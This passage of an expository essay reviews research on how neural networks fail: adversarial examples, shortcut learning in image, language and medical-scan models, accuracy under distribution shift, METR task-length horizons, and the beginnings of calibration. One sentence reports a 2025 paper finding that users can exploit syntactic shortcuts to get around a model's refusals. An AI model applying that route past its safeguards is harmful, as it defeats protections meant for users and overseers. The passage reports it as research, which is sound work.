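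Early evidence on physical objects, where an attacker can't control every pixel, was mixed. In 2017 Evtimov and colleagues reported robust attacks in the physical world, but Lu and colleagues reported that altered stop signs did not fool the standard detectors of the time.

People easily read the digits that fool a network. This shows that people and networks don't share these errors, but it can't show that people have no similar errors of their own. The search for the changes to the digits used the network's gradient, and nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's visual system, so people have only seen changes designed for networks. Changes designed for one network, when not enlarged, rarely fooled other networks either.

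Small changes can cause errors even when nobody has searched for harmful ones, contrary to another assumption in the sceptic's argument. Ford and colleagues found an example by accident after training an ImageNet classifier to tolerate Gaussian noise. The classifier was right on 57 per cent of images with the most severe level of that noise, but its accuracy fell to 10 per cent on the same kind of images in the published version of ImageNet-C. That version stores the images as JPEG files, and the compression leaves traces that people can hardly see. In one case the classifier's answer changed from "space shuttle", with 99 per cent confidence, to "submarine".

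## Experiments that reveal shortcut learning

A network can also fail on an unaltered image when it relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in other conditions where the task is the same. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, because they have learned to detect the grass.

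### How a shortcut passes the test

Training rewards any cue that lowers error. Suppose a developer wants a network to tell cows from camels and has equal numbers of each. The background (grass or sand) agrees with the label in 95 per cent of the training images. The animal's shape, as far as the network can measure it, gives the right answer in 90 per cent. If the two cues err independently, they disagree in 14 per cent of images:

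background right, shape wrong: 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5 per cent

background wrong, shape right: 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5 per cent

When the background and the shape indicate different labels, the background indicates the correct one about twice as often as the shape does. The network that makes the fewest errors on these data therefore classifies by background alone.

Developers usually shuffle their images and set some aside for testing. If the background agrees with the label in 95 per cent of the training images, the same is true of the test images, so a network that relies on the background alone scores 95 per cent. A network that relies on shape alone would score 90 per cent. But if the background agrees with the label in only half of the images the networks classify after deployment, the background network's accuracy falls to 50 per cent, the same as guessing, while the shape network's stays at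 90 per cent.

The background network's accuracy equals the share of images whose background matches the label. If that share falls slowly from 95 to 50 per cent, average accuracy falls with it, even though the network labels every cow on grass correctly and every cow on sand incorrectly throughout.

A developer can learn more from a test's errors than from its score. If a model that relied on background made 50 mistakes in a test of 1,000 images, all 50 would be animals on the wrong background, and a developer who looked through them might notice. If the background matched the label in every image, the model would make no mistakes for the developer to examine.

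### Stars, moons and simple rules

Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by how far they generalise. Overfitted rules fit the training images but fail on new images from the same source. Shortcuts work on new images from the same source but fail when conditions change. The intended solution works in both cases.

A small network trained to tell stars from moons illustrates shortcut learning. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. People usually go by shape, but the network learned to go by location, and its accuracy dropped to chance when stars and moons could appear anywhere.

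Location is an easy rule for this network because every pixel has its own connections to the first layer. A single weighted sum separates the stars from the moons if each pixel in the top right and bottom left quarters has a weight of +1 and every other pixel has a weight of −1. Recognising a star's shape wherever it appears takes much more than a single weighted sum. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not use this shortcut, because it applies the same weights at every position.

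Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to settle on simple rules. Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that the standard training procedure favours simple functions, and that the most common loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. This is partly because each image changes the weights in proportion to the gap between 1 and the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. In an untrained network with two classes, the probability is about 0.5 and so is the gap. Once an easy cue has raised the probability to 0.99, the gap is 0.01, and any harder cue in the same image changes the weights only a fiftieth as much as it would have at the start.

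This account can become circular if the only evidence that a cue is simple is that a network learned it. What counts as simple also depends on the network's design, training data and training procedure, as the convolutional network shows.

### Cats with elephant skin

An experimenter can find out which cue a network uses by showing it images in which two cues point to different categories. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) did this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four networks sorted the images into the same 16 categories that the group had used for distorted photographs.

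Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. AlexNet chose it 42.9 per cent of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2. (Many of the images were hard, and a substantial share of answers from both people and networks matched neither.)

A network can do well on ImageNet using texture alone. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of most objects. Its top five predictions included the correct label for 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs. They then replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a cue. When the small-patch network was trained and tested on these images, its top five predictions included the correct label for only 10 per cent of them.

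Training an ordinary ResNet-50 on the painted images raised its share of shape answers from 22 to 81 per cent, so the same design could learn shape once texture no longer predicted the label. Training on painted images also transferred better. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had the correct label among its five best guesses for only 16.4 per cent of painted images, while one trained on painted images did so for 82.6 per cent of ordinary photographs.

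The network trained on painted images also coped better with almost every distortion tested, except blur, without having trained on any of them. This benefit was broader than that of noise training in the group's earlier study, where tolerance of one kind of noise did not carry over to another. However, the network's top guess was right on only 60.2 per cent of ordinary photographs, compared with 76.1 per cent after normal training. Training on both kinds of image and then again on ordinary photographs raised this accuracy to 76.7 per cent.

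### Sentences that share words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for shortcuts in how networks decide whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it contains the same words. A network that answers "yes" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second gets the first pair right and the second wrong.

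They suspected networks of using this word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. Under the subsequence rule, the answer is "yes" if the second sentence appears as an unbroken string of words in the first, and under the constituent rule, it is "yes" if the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first. Training on MNLI, a standard dataset for this task, favours these rules. For example, 1,274 MNLI examples support the subsequence rule and 72 contradict it, so the rule is right in 94.7 per cent of the cases where it applies, almost exactly as often as the background in the cow example.

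McCoy and colleagues wrote HANS, a test set in which each rule is right on half the pairs and wrong on the rest. BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 84 per cent on MNLI's own test.

| Rule | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | BERT's accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

BERT was nearly always right on the half of the test where the answer was "yes" and usually wrong on the half where it was "no", so its overall accuracy of about 55 per cent was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The difficulty of the sentences does not explain the difference between the halves, since paid volunteers scored 75 per cent where the answer was "yes" and 77 per cent where it was "no". Trained linguists averaged 97 per cent overall.

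Earlier work had found that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues blamed the training data more than the network's design. They added 30,000 sentence pairs like those in HANS to the training set, enlarging it by about 8 per cent, and BERT then scored 100 per cent on HANS.

This repair did not always extend to kinds of sentence that the extra training left out. When the only passive sentences in the extra examples were ones that did not imply their partner, BERT got every passive pair wrong where the correct answer was "yes". McCoy and colleagues think BERT had probably learned to answer "no" whenever it saw a passive sentence, which would be a new shortcut created by the repair.

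### Chest scans that identify the hospital

Shortcuts can make models that read medical scans unreliable. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, where most scans came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, 34.2 per cent of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent at the National Institutes of Health and 1.0 per cent at Indiana University's network.

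A network trained to detect pneumonia on scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from the two systems combined, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana. The AUC is the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random scan with pneumonia than to a random scan without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The combined score was also higher than the network's score at either training hospital alone (0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH), because the hospital itself predicts the label. Mount Sinai supplied about 91 per cent of the pneumonia cases, and the NIH supplied about 80 per cent of the scans without pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan gives an AUC of 0.861 without using any information about the patients' lungs.

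Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital system a scan came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9 per cent of scans from both systems. One cue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided each NIH scan into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 per cent certainty.

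To test whether the network exploited this, they built five training sets of 20,000 patients. Each set had equal numbers of patients from the two systems and the same total number of pneumonia cases, but the split of cases between the systems varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
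| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network did at the training hospitals. At Indiana, every network trained on an uneven split did worse than the one trained on the even split. A developer who chose the network with the best test score at the training hospitals would have chosen the worst one for Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its scans showed pneumonia, but the gap between the two columns is large wherever the split is very uneven.

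The first networks for detecting COVID-19 had a more extreme version of this problem. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced a common training set. Every positive scan came from one collection, mostly assembled from figures in scientific papers, and every negative scan came from the NIH, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained on it did well on new scans from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on scans from Spain. Simpler networks showed the same drop, so excess capacity was not the cause.

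DeGrave and colleagues then tested individual cues. When they swapped the left-or-right markers between a positive and a negative scan, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the scan that received the positive scan's marker and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

A test at a new hospital will not expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in how patients were positioned appeared in both pairs of collections, so part of the performance retained in Spain may have come from shortcuts. Better data collection can remove some cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports an audit that found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative scans in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

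### A fault relative to what?

Geirhos and colleagues concede in their 2020 paper that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Nothing in the stars-and-moons images indicates that shape is the right rule, and in the cow example the network that followed the background used its data as well as possible. A shortcut is therefore arguably a fault only relative to an intention that was not in the data. The texture experiment fits this view. A cat-shaped piece of elephant skin has no true label, and participants were told that there was no right or wrong answer, so the experiment measured a difference between people and networks.

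This argument is right about the cause of many shortcuts. BERT's failures on HANS largely disappeared when McCoy and colleagues changed the training data but kept the same network. But the argument is little help to a hospital that wants to find pneumonia. Everyone involved knew what the chest-scan networks were for, but the training data captured that purpose poorly.

Whether a feature counts as a shortcut can depend on where people intend to use the system. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Such a network could work at every hospital that tests it on scans of treated patients, but it would fail in an emergency department, where patients have not yet received a tube and the diagnosis matters most.

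### Language and vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Models newer than BERT also use the word-overlap rules. *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which large language models relied on all three rules from HANS, as well as on cues such as negation, position and style.

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports another shortcut in newer language models, which rely on links between a sentence's grammatical form and its subject area. It also reports that a user can exploit these links to get around a model's refusals. The paper calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because those models' training data are not public, and it did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

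Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can also take a shortcut by answering from the question alone. Developers usually test these models without first training them on examples from the same benchmark. *TopoPerception* (2025) argues that the main danger is then a question whose wording or content gives the answer away, rather than an accidental pattern in the benchmark's data. *PragMatch* (2026) cites an experiment in which models answered questions about diagrams better than chance after the experimenters removed the diagrams.

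*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identified 124 misleading patterns in real images and found that even the best of 15 vision-language models often relied on them. Further training on artificial examples helped the models with patterns not included in that training, but somewhat reduced their overall performance.

Models differ in how much they rely on shortcuts. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, measured how strongly cues such as the surrounding scene or overlaid text influence a model's judgment of whether an object is present. Models that relied more on these cues also tended to be more easily misled by physical stickers, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across nine models that were not used to design the measure.

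The most direct test of leading models is a modern version of the cue-conflict experiment. In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash about relations between objects in computer-generated scenes. One question was whether a cube could pass between a cylinder and a sphere. In the picture, the cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap only 60, but the cube is closer to the camera. Its actual width in the scene is 1.12 units and the gap's is 1.85, so it fits. All three models answered that it does not, but they answered correctly when Dan gave them a map of the scene from above.

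For each of five spatial relations, the flat picture suggests the right answer in exactly half of the questions. At low reasoning effort, the models were 18 to 37 percentage points more accurate when the picture suggested the right answer than when it suggested the wrong one. For two of the relations, the misleading questions were also harder for other reasons. Excluding those two, the gap was 7 to 29 points. When given the objects' coordinates and a definition of each relation, the models answered 99 to 100 per cent of questions correctly, so their errors came from misreading the layout in the picture, not from reasoning about it.

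On questions of medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 was right 96 per cent of the time when the picture was right and 61 per cent when it was misleading. It would score about 94 per cent on a test where the picture was right for 95 per cent of questions, but it scored 78.5 per cent on Dan's balanced test. A system that followed only the picture would score 95 per cent on the first test and 50 per cent on the second, so GPT-5.5 took the shortcut only part of the time. BERT's results on HANS show a much larger gap between cases where the shortcut works and cases where it fails, but the tasks are too different to establish a trend.

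Dan points out that judging by how things appear in the picture would be sensible with natural images. In randomly arranged scenes, doing so gave the right answer for 82 to 99 per cent of the statements about four of the relations. People, too, correct only partly for distance, and when Opus 5.5 drew maps of the scenes, it corrected about as much as people do. But the problem also occurs with ordinary photographs, where the three models' accuracy was 10 to 22 points lower when an object's height in the picture was a misleading guide to its distance.

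High reasoning effort narrowed but did not close the gap for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 on questions about whether an object fits through an opening. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) tested a training method that makes a model describe the image before reasoning about it. On a test of language shortcuts, the method scored 59.3 and 52.6 in two comparisons, each about one point higher than an earlier reasoning model.

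### A missing rule and a learned cue

A shortcut in a neural network, like a gap in an expert system, can come from an unstated condition. MYCIN's advice on antibiotics held only for patients who would survive long enough to take them, and the rule "grass means cow" holds only where cows are on grass. If a programmer had written the rule about grass, a colleague could have read it and objected. But the network that Zech and colleagues used had 6,963,081 parameters, and reading them does not reveal which cues it relies on.

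To detect a shortcut, an experimenter usually has to suspect a particular cue, build inputs in which the cue and the intended feature indicate different answers, and count how often the network gives each answer. Animal researchers also have to suspect the right cue. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colour of its walls, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and their apparent ability to distinguish the colours disappeared once the researchers controlled for smell.

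Some methods suggest cues that nobody has thought of. DeGrave and colleagues used maps that highlight the parts of a scan that most influenced the answer, and a second kind of network that altered negative scans until they resembled positive ones. Both methods pointed to the markers that the researchers later exchanged by hand. Without such a search, researchers can miss even obvious cues. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department's scanners stored images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they inspected the images, after a network had distinguished the two departments' scans with 100 per cent accuracy.

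When rules are readable, a wrong rule is easier to find than a missing one, because a reader needs outside knowledge to notice what is absent. Readable rules are also easier to repair than a network. A programmer who finds a missing condition can write it into the rule, whereas a network's developer has to change the training data, retrain and test for whatever the network learned instead.

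## Measurements on new data and harder tasks

In a simpler kind of study, researchers collect new examples of the same task from another place or a later time and count a trained model's errors on them. They don't need to suspect a shortcut in advance. Because they don't damage the network, alter the images or pick examples because they cause errors, the results are closer to what an ordinary user would get.

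### A second ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they collected pictures from the original source, the photo-sharing site Flickr, and from about the same years as the originals. They paid online workers to select the pictures that showed the right object, with instructions close to the original ones. They then used both the old and new test sets to evaluate models from a decade of research.

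| Model | Data | Accuracy on old test set | Accuracy on new test set | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (best on the old set) | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| Best network | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| Random features (not a deep network) | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |

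With 10,000 new ImageNet pictures, chance explains a difference of about one point in accuracy. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test set came with 1.7 on the new one. These gains are evidence against the usual suspicion that developers had spent years tuning their models to the old test set, because the latest models, which had been tuned the most, should then have gained little on the new pictures. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder for the models. They were apparently not harder for people, whose average accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not change significantly.

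The better models lost fewer percentage points of accuracy, but robustness can also be measured by the relative increase in error. On CIFAR-10, the best network's error rate almost tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 per cent, while that of random features almost doubled, from 14.4 to 26.9 per cent.

### Gradual but steep

Recht and colleagues also varied how they chose the ImageNet pictures. For each picture, they recorded the share of workers who had selected it as an example of its class. When they chose pictures with an average share of 93 per cent, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the old test set. At 85 per cent they scored 3.2 points lower, and at 73 per cent (the set in the table) 11.8 points lower. Accuracy fell fairly steadily, by about 0.7 points for each one-point fall in the average share.

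This is a gradual decline, but Recht and colleagues also had good reason to describe the models as brittle. All three sets contain correctly labelled pictures from the same website, and most workers selected them. Yet accuracy varied by 14 points between the sets, about as much as it varied among all the convolutional networks that outperform AlexNet.

The old test set does not fit this pattern. Its average share was only 71 per cent, but models did much better on it than on the new set with 73 per cent. Noise in the workers' votes may be part of the reason. If 60 per cent of all workers would select a picture, it has a 38 per cent chance of getting at least seven votes out of ten. A test set chosen from a large pool by vote count will therefore include some pictures whose share of the vote is too high by chance, so the new set may be harder than its average share indicates.

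### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested how far this regularity extends. Existing theory only limits the gap between a model's accuracies on old and new data to a measure of the distance between the two sources. That distance is usually large, so the theory allows almost any result. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, tested each on old and new data, and plotted one accuracy against the other.

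The points formed lines. A line's R² is the share of the variation in new accuracy that it accounts for, with 1 being a perfect fit. R² was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet set and at least 0.99 for four other collections of pictures with the same labels as CIFAR-10. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data only moved the model along the line.

The lines are straightest on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with a position on the bell curve. An accuracy of 50 per cent becomes 0, 80 per cent becomes 0.84, and 95 per cent becomes 1.64. If a shift lowers every model's position by 0.4, a model with 95 per cent accuracy falls to 89, one with 80 falls to 67, and one with 60 falls to 44. The same shift lowers the best model's accuracy by six points and the worst model's by 16.

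Recht and colleagues offered a simple model that would produce such lines. Each picture has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on the skill minus the difficulty. If difficulties follow a bell curve, then

position on the new data = *u* × position on the old data + *v*

where *v* depends on how much harder the new pictures are on average, and *u* on how much the spread of difficulties has changed. They stressed that this was a plausible model and not an established explanation.

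A predictable decline in accuracy is evidence for graceful degradation. If models failed abruptly at the edge of their training data, two models with the same accuracy on the old test set would fail at slightly different points. A shift in the data would make one fail but not the other, so their accuracies on the new data would differ widely. On the rebuilt test sets, models with the same old accuracy have nearly the same new accuracy, and a developer can estimate how much accuracy a new model will lose before testing it on them.

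However, each line compares many models under one shift, while graceful degradation is defined by how one model performs as the shift grows. The pattern is also not special to neural networks. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which find the most similar training examples, lie on the same lines, as does logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Resistance to worst-case changes also seems to be separate from resistance to these shifts. When Recht and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on their new CIFAR-10 pictures, it landed almost exactly on the line of the ordinary networks.

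### Where the line breaks

A rebuilt test set introduces only a mild shift by design. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects shifts that arise in real use, and Miller and colleagues tested their models on three of its data sets.

For satellite images, the models trained on pictures from 2002 to 2013 and then classified pictures from 2016 to 2018. The line fitted well (R² of 0.98), even though the score was each model's accuracy in the region of the world where it did worst. The line fitted less well for wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in new locations, with an R² of 0.88 for networks that had first trained on ImageNet and 0.54 for those that had not.

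Camelyon17 showed no useful linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. This data set contains small patches of tissue from breast cancer patients, and the task is to detect tumours. The new patches come from a hospital not included in the training data, which has its own ways of staining and scanning slides. Among models with 95 per cent accuracy at the old hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing, to 95 per cent. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the spread but did not remove it.

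D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. Like the pictures of stars and moons, the training data and test set don't determine which of several rules a model learns, so models with equal test scores can behave very differently in use. The random numbers used to start training might determine which rule the model learns.

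Underspecification also makes average accuracy less useful to a hospital. If half of the candidate models stay at 95 per cent accuracy and half fall to 50, the average falls to 72.5, which looks like a moderate decline. But the hospital installs only one model, and it can't tell from the old test score whether that model will stay at 95 or fall to 50.

Gaussian noise is another exception, because accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images poorly predicted accuracy on noisy ones. Yet random noise is among the disturbances that advocates of neural networks had in mind when they first claimed graceful degradation.

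### Averages that hide a group

The ranking of two models can reverse on new data, as it did for the background and shape networks in the cow example. The average on the old data didn't reveal the background network's weakness because all its errors were on the small group of animals with an unusual background.

Plain accuracy mostly reflects the largest groups, so *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares methods by their average accuracy over groups and their accuracy on the worst group.

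In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that, across a whole series of models, higher accuracy on old data can go with lower accuracy on new data when some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain many nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the class. To fit a wrongly labelled picture, a model has to distinguish it from correctly labelled ones, and it can use nuisance features to do so. Relying on these features may reduce accuracy only a little on the old data, but a lot once their values shift. Sanyal and colleagues also proved that linear classifiers have a minimum error on new data that depends on the label noise and the nuisance features.

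Developers can use several methods to try to predict such losses without labeling the new data. According to *ODP-Bench* (2025), current methods fail when a misleading cue defines the groups. But when the researchers split one image collection by its seven categories, without a strong misleading cue, predicted and actual accuracy agreed fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

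### What broader training changed

Pre-training is a round of training on a larger or more varied dataset before the model learns its final task. Miller and colleagues found that its effect depended on the shift. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10 and satellite images but followed a different line for the wildlife photographs. On Camelyon17, pre-training did not make accuracy at the new hospital easier to predict.

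CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was a clearer departure. It learned from pictures and their captions on the web and could sort ImageNet photographs into classes without training on ImageNet's labels. On several collections of unusual pictures, such as sketches, it lost much less accuracy than ImageNet-trained classifiers that were equally accurate on ImageNet. CLIP may have been more robust, or it may have already seen many sketches in its training data from the web, while the other classifiers had not.

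This ambiguity is greater for the models of 2025 and 2026, because their developers train them on so much text and so many images that outsiders can seldom be sure what is new to them. Broad training has not removed the underlying weakness, since leading vision-language models still followed misleading cues in the shortcut experiments of those years. But tests that need a clean division between old and new data are difficult to run on these models, so evaluators can make the task harder instead.

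### Success against task length

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. AI agents, which are language models equipped with tools, then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's 50 per cent horizon is the length of task, in human working time rather than the model's, at which the model should succeed half the time.

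The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives two horizons for that model: 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Both come from a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that METR fits to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / 50 per cent horizon)^β)

The exponent β sets the slope. The two horizons imply a β of about 0.58 for Claude Opus 4.5, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. For comparison, the last column of the table shows an imaginary model with the same 50 per cent horizon and an 80 per cent horizon of four hours.

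| Human task length | Claude Opus 4.5, from the curve | Imaginary model with a steep curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 2 hours 25 minutes | 60% | 99% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 40% | 0.6% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 31% | under 0.01% |

Claude Opus 4.5 degrades far more gracefully, but many users would prefer the imaginary model because it is almost perfectly reliable on tasks of up to two hours and they would know roughly where it stops working. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, but there is no range of lengths over which it is safe to rely on. Even at 27 minutes, it fails one task in five. The forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reports METR's statement that the gap between the model's 50 and 80 per cent horizons reflects a flatter curve. It adds that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max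 had a shorter 50 per cent horizon but a slightly longer 80 per cent horizon, at 32 minutes.

If the curve held for very short tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 would reach 99 per cent success only on tasks of about seven seconds. That figure is unreliable. METR does not report 99 per cent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

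### What happens on a single task

In METR's tests, GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The smooth curve therefore doesn't seem to reflect a gradual decline in the chance of success on each task as it gets longer.

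METR normally runs each task six times. If every task near the horizon had a 50 per cent chance of success, all six runs would agree on only about 3 per cent of tasks, but they agreed on roughly two thirds. The curve is smooth mainly because tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for the model, just as the average over ten memories fell smoothly because their leads differed.

The shape of the curve supports the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. If its risk of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute of a task, its 80 per cent horizon would be 93 minutes. It was 27 minutes, so something other than length must be causing many of its failures on short tasks.

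METR's curve is also based only on whether each attempt succeeds or fails. An agent that completes nine tenths of a task and one that deletes the user's files both count as failures, so the curve can't show how severe an individual failure is.

### The latest horizons

Time-horizon estimates have changed with the method as well as with the models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, which raised the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320 minutes. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It corrected a calculation mistake in March 2026, and in May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

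In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

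METR warns against equating such a horizon with a week of any professional's work. The people it times are new to the project, so they take longer than an experienced employee would. Its tasks are also cleaner than most real work, with complete instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

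The writer Ramez Naam makes a stronger criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where he compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on research tasks inside the company. He finds that the real horizon at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. He is partly criticising other people's extrapolations, but his comparison supports METR's own warning that a horizon is specific to the kind of task measured.

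### Shifts that nobody collected

Studies on new data sample only the shifts that someone thought to collect, and the collector's choices affect the result. Recht and colleagues noted that they could have built an even harder ImageNet test set from correctly labelled Flickr pictures that more than half of the workers had selected. An ordinary change of data could therefore cause a larger drop than the 11 to 14 points they measured.

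Testing a model on more shifts only slowly reduces the uncertainty about how often it collapses. If a model got through ten shifts without a collapse, and the ten were a random sample of all the shifts it will ever meet, the results would still be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a collapse in up to about a quarter of all shifts. Real collections of shifts are not random samples, because they come from places where somebody kept the data and could label them, and they leave out conditions that have not occurred yet, such as a heatwave hotter than any on record.

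METR's choice of tasks had a similar effect. Its earlier set contained only tasks whose answers a computer could check, which are also the easiest for developers to use for reinforcement learning. The November update added some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, models had to design new AI evaluations in one of these tasks, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

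## Whether a failing network gives warning

On tasks that take a person 27 minutes, Claude Opus 4.5 fails about one time in five. Users can tolerate that failure rate far more easily if the output shows which tasks failed. A network can give a warning by assigning low confidence to a wrong answer or by declining to answer.

### Why a classifier always answers

An image classifier calculates a score for each class and returns the class with the highest one. Some class always has the highest score, so a classifier with the classes "cat", "dog" and "horse" will give one of those labels to a photograph of a truck. (An ordinary program can stop with an error message when it reaches an impossible operation, though it can also fail silently.)

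Most classifiers turn their scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

probability of a class = e^(score of that class) / sum of e^(score) over all classes

Softmax turns scores of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse into probabilities of 84.4, 11.4 and 4.2 per cent. A truck might score −7, −9 and −10, because it looks like none of the three animals. Softmax turns these scores into the same probabilities, since only the differences between scores affect the result. The classifier labels the truck "cat" with 84.4 per cent confidence.

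Some network designs can avoid high confidence in their mistakes. The radial basis function network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked had an average confidence of 1.2 per cent in its mistakes. A softmax over ten digits cannot go that low, because its highest probability is always at least 10 per cent.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the agreement between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. To measure it, a tester sorts a model's answers into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers:

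| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| 90–100% | 500 | 97% | 90% | 7 points |

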